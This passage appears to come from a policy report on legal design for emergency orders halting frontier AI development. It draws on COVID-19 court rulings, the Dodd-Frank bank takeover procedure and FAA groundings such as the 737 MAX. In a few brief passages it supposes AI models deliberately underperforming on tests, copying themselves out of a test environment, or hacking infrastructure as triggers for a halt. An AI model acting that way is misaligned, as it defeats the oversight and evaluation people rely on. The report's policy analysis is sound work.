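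Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the three dissenters, answered that Congress had added the list to expand the power rather than limit it. He added that everyone agreed the section allows quarantines, which arguably restrict people more than an eviction ban restricts landlords. He was right, but people expect a disease agency to order quarantines. The majority cared more about how unfamiliar the measure was than how harsh it was, and any order to halt AI development would also be unfamiliar.

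Two months earlier, Justice Brett Kavanaugh had cast the deciding vote to leave the ban in place, although he already thought it was unlawful, because it was due to end within weeks. Judges may tolerate an order of doubtful legality if it is about to expire, which is a practical reason to keep halt orders short.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has a true standby power. It may issue an emergency workplace rule without the usual public comment if employees face "grave danger" from harmful agents or "new hazards" and the rule is "necessary" to protect them. OSHA had used this power only nine times before COVID-19. Opponents challenged six of those rules in court, and only one survived intact. In November 2021 OSHA ordered employers with at least 100 workers to require each worker to get vaccinated or to wear a mask and test weekly. The rule covered about 84 million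 people.

The Supreme Court blocked OSHA's vaccine-or-test rule by 6–3 in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor* (2022), usually called *NFIB v. OSHA*. The majority held that Congress had given OSHA power over occupational hazards, whereas people can catch COVID-19 anywhere. It said OSHA could still protect researchers who handled the virus in laboratories, or people in unusually crowded workplaces. Justices Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan dissented, arguing that a new virus is plainly a new hazard and that the law doesn't require a workplace danger to exist only at work. Their reading seems better if one considers only the words of the law. The case shows that a court may block an order that seems to fall outside the agency's field, even if the danger literally meets the law's trigger.

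On the same day, the Court upheld a different vaccine rule. The health secretary may set conditions for hospitals that treat Medicare and Medicaid patients, including any the secretary "finds necessary in the interest of the health and safety" of those patients. The secretary used this power to require vaccination, with medical and religious exemptions, for about 10 million workers at most facilities in the two programs. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), five justices held that the rule fit the statute "neatly." They reasoned that the department had long regulated infection control, and that protecting patients from a deadly virus was obviously part of that work. The rule went further than earlier ones, but the majority said the secretary had never faced an infection problem of this size.

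Four justices dissented. Clarence Thomas argued that the department had assembled its authority from a "hodgepodge" of minor provisions, and Samuel Alito objected that it had skipped public comment on a rule it had taken two months to write. Only Chief Justice John Roberts and Kavanaugh were in the majority in both vaccine cases. They apparently thought that the department was doing its usual work on a larger scale and that the agency in the other case was not. The hospital rule was also a condition of federal funding, which providers could in principle refuse. All three decisions were emergency rulings about who was likely to win, so they are somewhat weaker precedents than decisions made after a full hearing.

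### A power with no end date

Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, could use two emergency laws. A 1976 law required her to end a declared emergency after 28 days unless the legislature extended it. A 1945 law let her issue "reasonable" orders that she considered "necessary to protect life and property" until she declared the emergency over. When the legislature refused to extend her declaration past April 30, 2020, she ended the emergency under the 1976 law, immediately declared it again, and kept a separate emergency in effect under the 1945 law. Her orders under these laws limited gatherings, closed businesses and, for a time, stopped nonessential medical procedures.

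In the Michigan Supreme Court's *In re Certified Questions from the United States District Court* (2020), all seven justices agreed that the governor could not escape the 28-day limit by declaring the same emergency twice. A 4–3 majority also struck down the 1945 law as an unlawful delegation of legislative power under the state constitution. Justice Stephen Markman reasoned that the broader and longer-lasting a power is, the more precise the standards for using it must be. The power granted by the 1945 law covered almost every activity and never expired, and he thought the words "reasonable" and "necessary" gave the governor no real guidance.

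Chief Justice Bridget McCormack replied in dissent that the law did have standards. It applied only in an emergency that endangered public safety, and she thought its standards were as precise as the subject allowed. Her objection is serious in the case of AI, because nobody can write detailed instructions for a danger that hasn't appeared yet. But Markman's reasoning suggests that a legislature that can't be precise about the danger can still limit how long the power lasts.

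The court declined to strike only the offending words, so the whole law was invalid. In a later order in the same case, it refused to delay the ruling's effect as a precedent. Little changed at first, because the state health director issued similar orders under a public health statute. A catering company then challenged that statute too. In *T & V Associates, Inc. v Director of Department of Health* (2023), Judge Gadola of the Michigan Court of Appeals revived its claim, more than two years after the order at issue had expired. The company had closed its banquet hall by then, and a right to sue does little for a halted business unless the court must rule by a deadline.

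### An order made without the required procedure

Wisconsin's health department had authority to take "all emergency measures necessary to control communicable diseases." In April 2020 its head, Andrea Palm, ordered people to stay at home, closed nonessential businesses and banned most travel. That May, in *Wisconsin Legislature v. Palm*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court voted 4–3 to strike down nearly all of the order. The majority held that an order binding everyone in the state was a rule, so the department should have used the emergency rulemaking procedure, which lets legislators suspend a rule. It also held that parts of the order went beyond the statute. The dissenters pointed out that the law let the department make rules "or issue orders," and that even emergency rulemaking could take weeks. The ruling took effect at once, and some bars reopened that night.

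Federal law similarly distinguishes a rule for everyone from an order directed at particular parties. Stopping one company's training run would almost certainly count as an order. A halt on every developer would look much more like a rule, which normally requires public comment. An agency can skip public comment for "good cause," as the health department successfully did with the hospital rule. But four justices would have rejected the department's claim of good cause, partly because vaccines had been available for ten months before it acted.

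### An order that violated a constitutional right

New York's legislature had authorized Governor Andrew Cuomo to issue directives to cope with an epidemic. In the fall of 2020 he limited religious services to 10 people in the areas with the most serious outbreaks and 25 in the next tier, but set no such limit for businesses he classed as essential, which included acupuncturists and campgrounds. In *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*, the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to block the limits on services. The majority held that the limits treated worship worse than comparable activities and were much stricter than necessary, a ruling that did not depend on the wording of the state law. Justice Sotomayor argued in dissent that services should be compared to concerts and lectures, where people also sit together indoors for a long time, and which New York had treated at least as strictly. Chief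 Justice Roberts dissented because Cuomo had already lifted the limits for the churches and synagogues that sued.

Six months earlier, the Court had voted 5–4 not to block California's limits on worship. Justice Amy Coney Barrett had since replaced Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, so the change probably had more to do with the Court's new membership than with the facts.

AI companies don't have a comparable right to train models, and ordinary businesses usually lost when they claimed that closures violated their rights. But a halted company would similarly compare its treatment with that of its rivals. An official who stopped one laboratory while another kept running an equally capable model would need a good explanation, especially after a public quarrel with the halted company.

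### Drafting rules for an AI halt

If Congress wants officials to be able to stop training runs, internal use or public access, the safest course is to name each of these powers in the statute. A catch-all at the end of a list is a poor substitute, because judges tend to read it in light of the listed examples. A court that followed the majority's reasoning in the eviction case would probably conclude that H.R. 9917 doesn't allow an order to stop a training run, because its list omits training runs.

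Congress can name the measures without predicting the danger. The OSHA dissenters noted that the Congress of 1970 could not have foreseen COVID-19, and today's Congress is no better placed to foresee how an AI system might get out of control. Because this could happen in many ways but be stopped in only a few, a statute can combine a broad trigger with a narrow list of measures.

The power should also match the agency's job. CISA protects computer networks and critical infrastructure, so an order to shut down a model that was hacking power stations would look like its normal work, but an order to stop a company from automating its own research would not. Congress could give the power to issue the second kind of order to another agency or state plainly that CISA's job now includes it, but it should not leave a court to infer that CISA has this authority.

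A statutory standard to guide officials matters more than it used to. In *NFIB v. OSHA*, Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Alito, wrote that if the workplace law gave OSHA unlimited discretion, it would probably be unconstitutional. On their view, a drafter who fixes vagueness by granting unlimited power creates another defect. Only three justices took this position, and the current federal test is far easier to pass, but a better standard takes little effort to write.

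Drug law provides a good model. It lets the Attorney General temporarily ban a new drug to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety," after considering factors listed in the statute, such as how people are abusing the drug and its risk to public health. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld that power in *Touby v. United States* (1991). An AI law could similarly direct officials to consider test results, the developer's ability to contain the model, and whether a narrower measure would work.

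The Michigan case shows that a time limit needs a rule against restarting it. The grid law's 15-day orders can be renewed indefinitely, so the same design would give weak protection to a company that had stopped training. A halt law could allow one or two renewals on fresh evidence and require an act of Congress for any further extension. But if Congress deadlocked and no permit system remained in force, the halt would end even if the model were still dangerous.

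Finally, the statute should specify the procedure for an order against one company and for an order against all of them. It should also keep its measures in separate clauses so that a court can strike one down without losing the rest. Mark and Scher (2025) warn in *Governing AI R&D* that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. Congress can write a faster procedure, but an agency that invents its own shortcut risks having a court strike down its order, as happened in Wisconsin.

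### Free speech claims

Even a clear statute must comply with the Constitution, and AI companies' most novel arguments would be under the First Amendment. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms, which researchers use to communicate ideas, but not weights. It probably also protects text that a person uses a model to write, though the model has no speech rights of its own. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors halting the development of superintelligence, so he has a stake in the answer.

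The main precedent on whether code is speech is inconclusive. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, challenged export rules that required a license to publish his encryption program. A federal appeals panel agreed in 1999 that source code written for people to read was speech, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court could decide. The case for treating model weights as speech is much weaker, because they are billions of numbers that no one can read as an argument. But people do publish them, and researchers learn a great deal from studying them.

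Scholars disagree more sharply about whether the First Amendment protects model output. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that it generally does, because of the rights of the people who create the models and of those who use or read the results. Peter Salib contends that the output is not protected speech, since nobody at the company intends or even knows what the model will produce. The argument from readers' rights seems stronger for a chatbot that answers questions about politics, but it has little force when the government is trying to stop an agent from breaking into a computer network.

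The legal risk therefore depends partly on the kind of halt. An order to stop a training run restricts computation, so a company would struggle to show that the government was suppressing a particular message. The company could argue that training is a step toward speech, as printing is, but a court would probably apply a fairly forgiving test if the order was aimed at hacking ability or loss of control. Withdrawing a public chatbot would be harder to defend because millions of people use it to read and write, and a halt triggered by a model's opinions would be the hardest to defend.

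A ban on publishing research would be much harder to defend. Mark and Scher class it as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs, which courts presume to be unconstitutional unless the speech threatens direct, immediate and irreparable harm. They are more optimistic about requiring approval before a company releases a model, which they compare to an administrative licensing scheme. Since a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court has generally required such schemes to provide a quick decision and prompt review in court. A halt law that did not restrict the publication of research, and set a separate procedure for releasing weights, would avoid much of this litigation.

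### Property and due process claims

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, but usually not when a regulation stops someone from using their property for a while. During the Second World War the government closed gold mines to free up workers and equipment. In 1958 the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* that the government owed the owners nothing, because it had not taken possession of the mines. In 2002 the Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Under these precedents, an AI company forced to stop a training run for two months would probably lose a claim for compensation.

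Seizing a model's weights would be different, because the Court has treated physical takings much more strictly. The powers in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 act include seizure. Judges disagree about eviction bans, which fall between the two because a landlord keeps the building but can't remove the occupant. In 2024 a divided federal appeals court allowed landlords to seek compensation for the CDC's ban, even though the Supreme Court had found that the CDC had no power to impose it. A halt that a court later found unlawful could therefore still cost the government money. But a successful takings claim normally leads to payment and would not by itself force officials to let a dangerous run continue.

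Due process is easier to satisfy if the statute provides a prompt hearing. Mark and Scher consider the due process risk of an approval system negligible, though they advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A halt is a harder case than a refused permit because it interrupts lawful activity already under way. Courts still allow the government to act before holding a hearing in an emergency. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let federal inspectors immediately stop a dangerous mining operation, partly because the operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days.

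Pennsylvania's highest court applied similar reasoning in April 2020, when it upheld the governor's closure of every business he did not consider "life-sustaining." It rejected the owners' takings claim because the closure was temporary, and their due process claim because they could apply for a waiver afterward. Three of the seven justices dissented in part over whether that process was good enough. The five-day deadline in H.R. 9917 looks like the one in mining law, but under the bill silence counts as a denial, so a company could lose without anyone reading its evidence.

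## The 2008 bank rescue law and the standing power to wind up failing financial firms

In 2008, Congress rushed through a rescue law in thirteen days because no existing law fitted the financial firms that were collapsing. In 2010, it created a standing procedure for taking over failing financial firms. The government must go to a judge before it takes over an unwilling company, but if the judge doesn't rule within 24 hours, the takeover can go ahead. Mining inspectors, by contrast, can close a dangerous operation before hearing from its owner.

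### September 2008

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) has long had the power to take over a failed bank, sell it and protect its insured depositors. In 2008 this power didn't extend to Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, or to the parent company of American International Group (AIG), an insurer that had made huge bets on mortgage debt. Without a buyer or a lender, these companies would have to file for bankruptcy.

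Lehman was nearly sold to the British bank Barclays, which began examining its books on September 12 and soon found $52 billion of assets that it thought Lehman had overvalued (FDIC 2011). Barclays dropped the deal on September 14 because it couldn't get immediate approval from British regulators. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York then refused to fund a wind-down, which Lehman expected to take six months, and Lehman filed for bankruptcy early the next morning. On September 16 the Federal Reserve (the Fed) agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. Officials later said they had no legal way to lend Lehman what it needed. Some economists dispute this and think that officials also feared a political backlash.

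Lehman's bankruptcy involved 209 subsidiaries, four bodies of US law and proceedings in more than eighty foreign jurisdictions, according to *The Failure Resolution of Lehman Brothers* (Fleming and Sarkar, 2014). The panic spread much faster than any court could work. Investors tried to withdraw about $40 billion in two days from a single money market fund that had lent to Lehman, and they pulled about $310 billion out of money market funds in a week.

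In a three-page draft dated September 20, *Legislative Proposal for Treasury Authority to Purchase Mortgage-Related Assets* (2008), the U.S. Treasury asked Congress for the power to buy bad mortgage assets from financial firms. Section 8 provided that the Treasury secretary's decisions "may not be reviewed by any court of law or any administrative agency." The law President George W. Bush signed on October 3 was very different.

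| Part | Treasury's draft, September 20 | The act, October 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Up to $700 billion at any one time | $250 billion at first, $100 billion more if the President certified the need, and the last $350 billion unless Congress enacted a refusal |
| Court review | None | Courts could set aside arbitrary or unlawful actions, but could rarely issue injunctions |
| Oversight | A report to Congress within three months of the first use, then every six months | A report within 60 days, then monthly; an oversight board, a congressional panel and a special inspector general |
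| Conditions for firms | Whatever the secretary chose | A stake for the government in most firms that sold assets; limits on executive pay |
| Duration | Two years | To the end of 2009, extendable to October 2010 |

Most of these safeguards were already in the bill that the House rejected on September 29, by 228 votes to 205. The stock market fell about 7 percent that day. The Senate then added tax breaks and temporarily raised the limit on insured deposits from $100,000 to $250,000, and the House passed the bill four days after rejecting it. So negotiators had written the main legal protections in little more than a week, and the remaining time went to finding votes. Some of the bargaining had little to do with the emergency. The law firm Willkie (2008) reported that the administration was resisting Senator Christopher Dodd's proposal to put 20 percent of any profits into affordable housing.

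The officials who will use a crisis law tend to write its first draft, and they have little reason to limit their own powers. In 2008 Congress had just enough time to object. But the act also contained a very broad clause letting the Treasury secretary buy any financial instrument if he judged this necessary for financial stability and consulted the chairman of the Fed. Within two weeks Treasury had changed its plan and was buying shares in banks, which a law limited to mortgage assets would not have allowed. The COVID-19 rulings support a narrow list of measures, and this example is a reason against one, though a weaker reason for AI, where there are fewer measures to list.

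### Three keys and a 24-hour deadline

Congress's permanent answer was the Orderly Liquidation Authority, Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. It lets the FDIC take over a failing financial company and wind it up. People in finance call it a "three keys" process because the Fed, the FDIC and the Treasury secretary must normally all agree. The U.S. Code sets out the steps:

1. **Recommendation.** At least two-thirds of the serving members of the Fed's Board of Governors, and two-thirds of those on the FDIC's board, vote to recommend a takeover in writing. They must explain how the company's failure would affect financial stability, how likely a private rescue is, and why ordinary bankruptcy would not be appropriate.
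2. **Finding.** The Treasury secretary consults the President and decides whether the case meets seven conditions.
3. **Consent or petition.** If the company's directors agree, the secretary appoints the FDIC as receiver and the case never reaches a judge. If they object, the secretary must petition the federal district court in Washington, D.C.
4. **Secret hearing.** The secretary files the petition under seal, and the judge hears the company's objections in private. Anyone who recklessly reveals the case risks up to five years in prison.
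5. **Ruling or default.** If the judge has not ruled within 24 hours of receiving the petition, the law treats it as granted and the FDIC takes over.

Who gives the second approval depends on the type of company. For a firm whose largest US subsidiary is a securities broker, the Securities and Exchange Commission votes in place of the FDIC's board, as it probably would have for Lehman. For an insurance group such as AIG, the director of the Federal Insurance Office, a single official, must approve.

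The secretary must find that the company is in default or in danger of it, that its failure under ordinary law would seriously harm US financial stability, and that no private alternative can prevent the default. The secretary must also find that a takeover would reduce the harm, and that its effect on creditors and shareholders is appropriate given the benefit. The last two conditions are that a regulator has ordered the company to convert into shares any debt the regulator can force it to convert, and that the company meets the law's definition of a financial company, which generally requires at least 85 percent of its revenue to come from financial activities.

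The judge can examine only two of the seven findings: that the company is in default or in danger of it, and that it is a financial company. The judge asks only whether the secretary was "arbitrary and capricious" in making them. The company cannot use this hearing to dispute whether its failure would endanger the economy, which is the most contestable question in the case. If the secretary loses, the judge must give reasons immediately, and the secretary can correct the petition and file it again. The company can appeal a loss within 30 days on the same two questions, but no court may suspend the takeover in the meantime, so the FDIC could have sold most of the company by the time it won.

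Congress required court review before a takeover because a takeover is so hard to undo. It kept the petition secret because news of one could start a run on the company. If the judge doesn't rule, the government prevails, as it does when a request for reconsideration under H.R. 9917 goes unanswered. But here the government could not prevail simply by ignoring the company, because the failure to respond would be the judge's. Several states challenged Title II, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that they had no standing to sue, so it didn't decide whether one day of court review, limited to two questions, is enough due process.

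Once in control, the FDIC must replace the managers responsible for the failure. It can move the healthy parts of the business into a temporary "bridge" company, keep them running and look for a buyer. It can also borrow from the Treasury, and if selling the assets does not repay the loan, it must charge creditors who received extra payments and then the rest of the industry. The receivership ends after three years but can be extended twice, by a year each time, and beyond that only to finish lawsuits. The secretary must report to Congress within 24 hours of appointing the FDIC.

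### Living wills

Title I of the Dodd-Frank Act requires large financial companies to write resolution plans, usually called living wills, explaining how someone could wind them up quickly. A receiver who takes over at short notice needs to know how the company works, so a plan has to show which legal entity runs each line of business, where the money comes from, which computer systems the company depends on, and which foreign countries would be involved. If regulators don't find the plan credible, they can impose stricter requirements and eventually make the company sell parts of itself.

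This preparation would have helped at Lehman. Its US brokerage employed many of the foreign subsidiaries' staff and owned computer systems that the whole group used, so closing one entity could disable the others.

But William Kroener, a former general counsel of the FDIC, pointed out that companies must write the plans for ordinary bankruptcy, not for a Title II takeover (Kroener (2012), in *Comment on Orderly Liquidation under Title II of Dodd-Frank and Chapter 14*). That makes sense if bankruptcy is the preferred outcome and Title II is the last resort, and the FDIC expects the information to be valuable either way. Still, the company has planned for a procedure that the government would use Title II to avoid.

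### How Lehman might have fared

In April 2011 the FDIC published an estimate that, if Title II had existed in 2008, Lehman's general unsecured creditors, who had lent without collateral, could have recovered 97 cents on the dollar. Lehman's bankruptcy plan at the time of the estimate projected about 21 cents for senior unsecured creditors.

Lehman's parent company had about $210 billion in assets, and potential buyers had doubts about $50 billion to $70 billion of them. The study assumed that those doubtful assets would lose $40 billion. Shareholders and junior lenders would absorb the first $35 billion. The other creditors, who had claims of about $175 billion, would lose the remaining $5 billion, or roughly 3 cents on the dollar.

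The study's estimate depends on the assumption that the rest of Lehman's assets would hold their value during a financial crisis. If they had fallen by 10 percent, the same arithmetic would give creditors about 89 cents on the dollar, and a fall of 40 percent would give them about 63. The study also assumed that creditors of Lehman's subsidiaries would make no claims on the parent company's guarantees. *Imagining a Lehman Resolution* (2011), a post on the bankruptcy law blog Credit Slips, remarked that with stable assets and a generous buyer "it is quite easy to get to a very high recovery."

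The buyer in the study was Barclays, and the FDIC was confident it could have resolved the British regulators' concerns by sharing losses or leaving out the doubtful assets. The FDIC also assumed a long lead time, with its staff starting work at Lehman in March 2008, after another investment bank, Bear Stearns, nearly collapsed. Regulators could have given Lehman until July to find a buyer or raise money, and the FDIC would have marketed the company in August and taken sealed bids in early September.

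Kroener argued that this amounted to assuming perfect information. When the brokerage MF Global failed in 2011, about $1.6 billion stayed missing for almost six months. He also doubted that foreign regulators would cooperate so smoothly, since substantial funds had been trapped in Lehman's foreign subsidiaries. He added that the FDIC could use funds worth only 10 percent of the company's assets for the first 30 days, or until someone valued the company, which was probably less than Lehman needed at once. Kroener was promoting a rival plan for a new chapter of the bankruptcy code, so he had a reason to find fault, but these are strong objections. In the newspaper column *Please let's not pretend that averting the next Lehman will be easy*, Foley called Lehman "the easy one" and said the FDIC should try the exercise on AIG. Foley also asked whether the agency would have enough staff if several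 firms failed together.

The comparison with bankruptcy has also become less favorable to the FDIC. By 2019, general unsecured creditors of Lehman's parent company had recovered 45 percent of their claims, according to *Creditor Recovery in Lehman's Bankruptcy* (2019), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog. All of Lehman's outside creditors had recovered about 31 percent, or 21 to 26 percent after adjusting for the years they had waited. Much of the improvement came from a rebound in asset prices that nobody could have counted on in 2008.

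The 97-cent estimate is too optimistic, but the study is more believable when it attributes most of the benefit to planning, examining the books and running a competitive sale. If the FDIC had held the same legal power but started on September 12 with no knowledge of the firm, it might have done little better than Barclays did that weekend. The study also reports that the prospect of a takeover makes managers look harder for another solution. From 2008 to 2010 the FDIC began preparing to close 432 banks, and 110 of them found a buyer or new capital instead.

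### Why regulators did not use it in March 2023

Title II seemed designed for events like those of March 2023, when two large banks failed within three days. California closed Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), the country's 16th largest bank, on Friday, March 10. New York closed Signature Bank, the 29th largest, on Sunday, March 12. That evening the Treasury, the Fed and the FDIC announced that depositors at both banks would get all their money, including deposits above the $250,000 insurance limit. The agencies promised SVB's customers access on Monday morning (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Treasury, Fed, and FDIC Issue Joint Statement*, 2023).

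Regulators most likely left Title II unused because it doesn't cover insured banks, which the FDIC could already take over under older law. Congress had written it for companies like Lehman that fell outside that law. Regulators could in principle have used it on SVB's parent company, but once the FDIC had taken over the bank, the parent's failure no longer posed much of a threat. The parent filed for ordinary bankruptcy on March 17.

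A 1991 law normally requires the FDIC to handle a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, which usually means that large depositors take losses. That weekend, regulators feared that such losses would start runs on other banks, so they needed the law's "systemic risk exception," described in the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2023). The exception requires the same two-thirds votes of the Fed and FDIC boards as Title II and the same decision by the Treasury secretary after consulting the President, but it does not require a judge's approval. The secretary must find that the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability and that departing from it would help.

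The whole process took "roughly 2 days," according to *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. Both boards voted unanimously. This is good evidence that three separate bodies can agree over a weekend, at least when their staffs already work together and watch the same data. It doesn't settle whether an AI halt should require such agreement.

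The secretary must document each use of the exception and notify Congress within three days, and the GAO must then review it. In this case, the GAO found that the decision had probably helped, since withdrawals from banks outside the 25 largest slowed the following week and then stabilized, but it couldn't tell what would have happened otherwise. The FDIC later estimated its losses on the two banks at $18.5 billion, about $15.8 billion of it from protecting uninsured depositors, according to remarks by its chairman that Compliance Alliance reposted. Other banks had to cover that part through a special charge.

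Critics of the exception worry about moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. The Congressional Research Service adds that officials with broad powers may have "itchy trigger fingers" and that two mid-sized banks posed little danger on their own. In the 2008 crisis, officials had already relied on the exception for guarantee programs open to healthy banks, although Congress had plainly meant it for failing ones. In 2010 Congress limited the exception to banks already in receivership.

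The events of March 2023 therefore provide little evidence about whether Title II works, because officials never had a good occasion to use it on a bank. The Swiss case is more worrying. Regulators there had spent years preparing a plan to wind up Credit Suisse, but that same month the government chose an emergency decree and a hurried takeover by UBS instead. Officials may avoid using a drastic, untested power even if they have prepared to use it.

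### Would the model work for AI?

If Congress copied Title II for frontier AI, two expert bodies would recommend halting a training run, a cabinet secretary would make the finding, and a judge would have a day to check the most factual parts of it. The judge could easily decide whether the company was a frontier developer. It would be harder to decide whether the model was dangerous or about to become so, because AI has no equivalent of default, the test that makes this question manageable for financial firms.

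A company defaults when it fails to pay a debt, which anyone with the contract and the bank records can confirm. Banks also have to meet capital requirements, and once a bank falls below the lowest threshold, its regulator has up to 90 days to close it. These measures are not always reliable. Lehman's managers and its potential buyers disagreed about the value of tens of billions of dollars of assets, and SVB collapsed within days when its depositors ran. But people agree on what the measures are supposed to capture. A score on an AI test, by contrast, may show what a model can do in the test but not what it would do elsewhere, and a model may perform badly on purpose.

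Congress could write a substitute into law, such as evidence that a model had copied itself out of a test environment. A judge could check that in 24 hours. But a law copied from Title II would bar the company from arguing that the evidence didn't show a serious danger. That limit is easier to defend for a failing bank, whose shareholders have usually lost most of their money already. An AI company facing a halt could be the most valuable company in the world, and a mistaken order could cost its investors huge sums. But a halt is less final than a liquidation, since a company that keeps its staff and its weights can start again.

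The day of court review is also a problem. A bank keeps operating while the judge considers the petition, and the secrecy rule is meant to stop depositors from withdrawing their money before the ruling. A training run would also continue for that day, and the company, knowing that an order was probably coming, could copy its weights to another country or hurry to finish the run. An AI version of Title II would need a short freeze on the run while the judge decided, and that freeze would be a halt order that took effect without a court's approval.

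The analogy is weakest at the endpoint. From the first day, the FDIC aims to sell the business, pay the creditors and close the receivership within a few years, after which the failing company no longer exists. A dangerous model stays dangerous when a halt order lapses, and selling it to a more responsible owner would not change that. Officials could delete the model, but the company might still know how to train another.

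Living wills would transfer to AI much better. H.R. 9917 would require companies to be able to shut their systems down, and a shutdown plan would make them explain how they would do it. The plan could list every copy of the weights, the data centers that run them, the people who can stop a run, and the hospitals or utilities that would need a backup. Regulators could reject a plan that wasn't credible and restrict the company until it submitted a better one. The plan should be written for the order that officials would actually issue, to avoid the mismatch Kroener found in banking. It would be useful even without an agreed trigger, because a company that discovered a danger by itself would need the same information to stop safely.

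## Orders that take effect at once in aviation, nuclear power and medicine

Copying the bank takeover law for AI would let a training run continue for a day while a judge considered the case. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and, for drug trials, the FDA can avoid that delay by stopping a dangerous activity first and hearing the company's objections later.

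| | FAA emergency order | NRC immediately effective order | FDA clinical hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal standard | The Administrator believes an air safety emergency requires immediate action | Public health, safety or interest requires it, or the violation was willful | A listed ground, such as unreasonable risk to patients or too little information to judge the risk |
| Who signs | The Administrator | The Commission or its senior staff | The director of the division reviewing the drug |
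| When it binds | At once | At once | At once, even by telephone |
| Challenge | Federal appeals court, within 60 days | A hearing, and a motion to lift the immediate effect, within 20 days | Reconsideration inside the FDA; the hold rule sets no deadline |
| To restart | The Administrator decides the ban is no longer necessary | Depends on the order | The company fixes the listed problems and the FDA tells it to proceed |

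### How the FAA grounds aircraft

*Regulations and orders*, a section of the U.S. Code, allows the FAA's Administrator to issue an emergency order when "of the opinion" that an air safety emergency requires immediate action. The Administrator may skip notice and the usual hearing procedures but must "begin a proceeding immediately" about the emergency. The section does not limit how long an order can last.

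The FAA can also act quickly by issuing an emergency airworthiness directive, which requires the owners of a type of aircraft to make specified inspections or repairs before the next flight. It can use an emergency certificate order to take away one pilot's or airline's permission to operate.

Someone who loses a certificate gets an unusually quick outside review. According to *How to file Emergency Appeals*, published by the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, the holder has two days to ask the board to review whether there is really an emergency, and the board must rule within five days. Under the procedural rules on FindLaw, a judge decides that question from written filings, without a hearing. The holder also has ten days to appeal the order itself, and the hearing must finish within thirty days. The holder must surrender the certificate in the meantime.

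Congress added the five-day review to the U.S. Code in 2000. That review would suit an order against a single AI company better than the procedure in H.R. 9917, which also allows five days but leaves the decision to the Secretary who issued the order.

### The 737 MAX

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA left the model in service and on November 7 issued an emergency directive warning that faulty readings from a sensor could cause MCAS, the plane's new flight-control software, to force it into a dive (AIN, 2019).

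On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. China grounded the model the next day. The FAA's *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019) told foreign regulators on March 11 that the agency had sent staff to help the investigators. On March 12, Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, suspended the model's flights from 19:00 UTC, although its *Suspension of Flight Operations* (2019) noted that the exact causes of the crash were "still being investigated." Dozens of countries grounded the plane while the FAA kept saying it was safe, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019).

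In April 2023 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that FAA engineers in the office overseeing Boeing had recommended grounding the 737 Max because the crashes looked similar. Wallace of CNN added that other data suggested the crashes did not involve the same system. Shepardson of Reuters reported that an engineer's draft analysis of March 12 put the risk to the fleet at more than 13 times the FAA's guideline. AVweb's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max* reports that senior officials told the inspector general they wanted more detailed data before deciding, and that emails from those days support their account.

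That data arrived on March 13. Wreckage from the Ethiopian crash showed how the aircraft was configured just after takeoff, and analysts had refined the satellite tracking of its flight path. Together, the wreckage and tracking data revealed similarities to the Lion Air crash. Boeing recommended a worldwide suspension the same day, and Acting Administrator Daniel Elwell signed the order, which the FAA published as *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019).

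Elwell found only that the similarities between the crashes warranted further investigation of "the possibility of a shared cause." The FAA therefore didn't wait for proof, but it was still the last major aviation regulator to act, three days after the second crash, as NBC San Diego reported. No other MAX crashed during those three days, but if the draft risk analysis was roughly right, the FAA was taking a serious chance with passengers' lives. The FAA had also certified the plane, which may have made officials reluctant to admit a mistake, although the inspector general saw the delay as typical of the agency, which likes to have detailed data.

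The order let planes already in the air finish their flights but not take off again. The FAA could permit flights without passengers for storage, repairs and testing, and could issue experimental certificates so that Boeing could test a new design. An AI halt could similarly allow isolated tests of a repaired model.

### Returning the MAX to service

The order named no specific repair and would last until the Administrator decided it was no longer needed. The FAA found that the two accidents had a common cause and proposed the required fixes on August 6, 2020, almost 17 months after the grounding. It approved a revised design on November 17 and lifted the order the next day. Airlines also had to train their pilots and carry out maintenance before flying the planes again.

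The FAA avoided a gap between the emergency order and its replacement. According to its 2020 notice under the same title, the ban on existing US planes ended only when a new airworthiness directive took effect, and that directive required the fixes before any further flight. Newly certified planes could fly at once because they had to match the revised design. Perez observes that the planes' return to service did not have to wait for investigators to finish their work on the accidents. The FAA needed a fix that removed the danger, which is more sensible than requiring a complete account of what went wrong.

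The grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing more than $20 billion, according to 2LT's *Some US FAA staff said Boeing 737 MAX should be grounded*. Evidently, requiring a proceeding to start immediately doesn't make it short. An AI company facing a halt with no deadline would worry about a similarly long delay, particularly if its competitors were still training models.

### The faster grounding of January 2024

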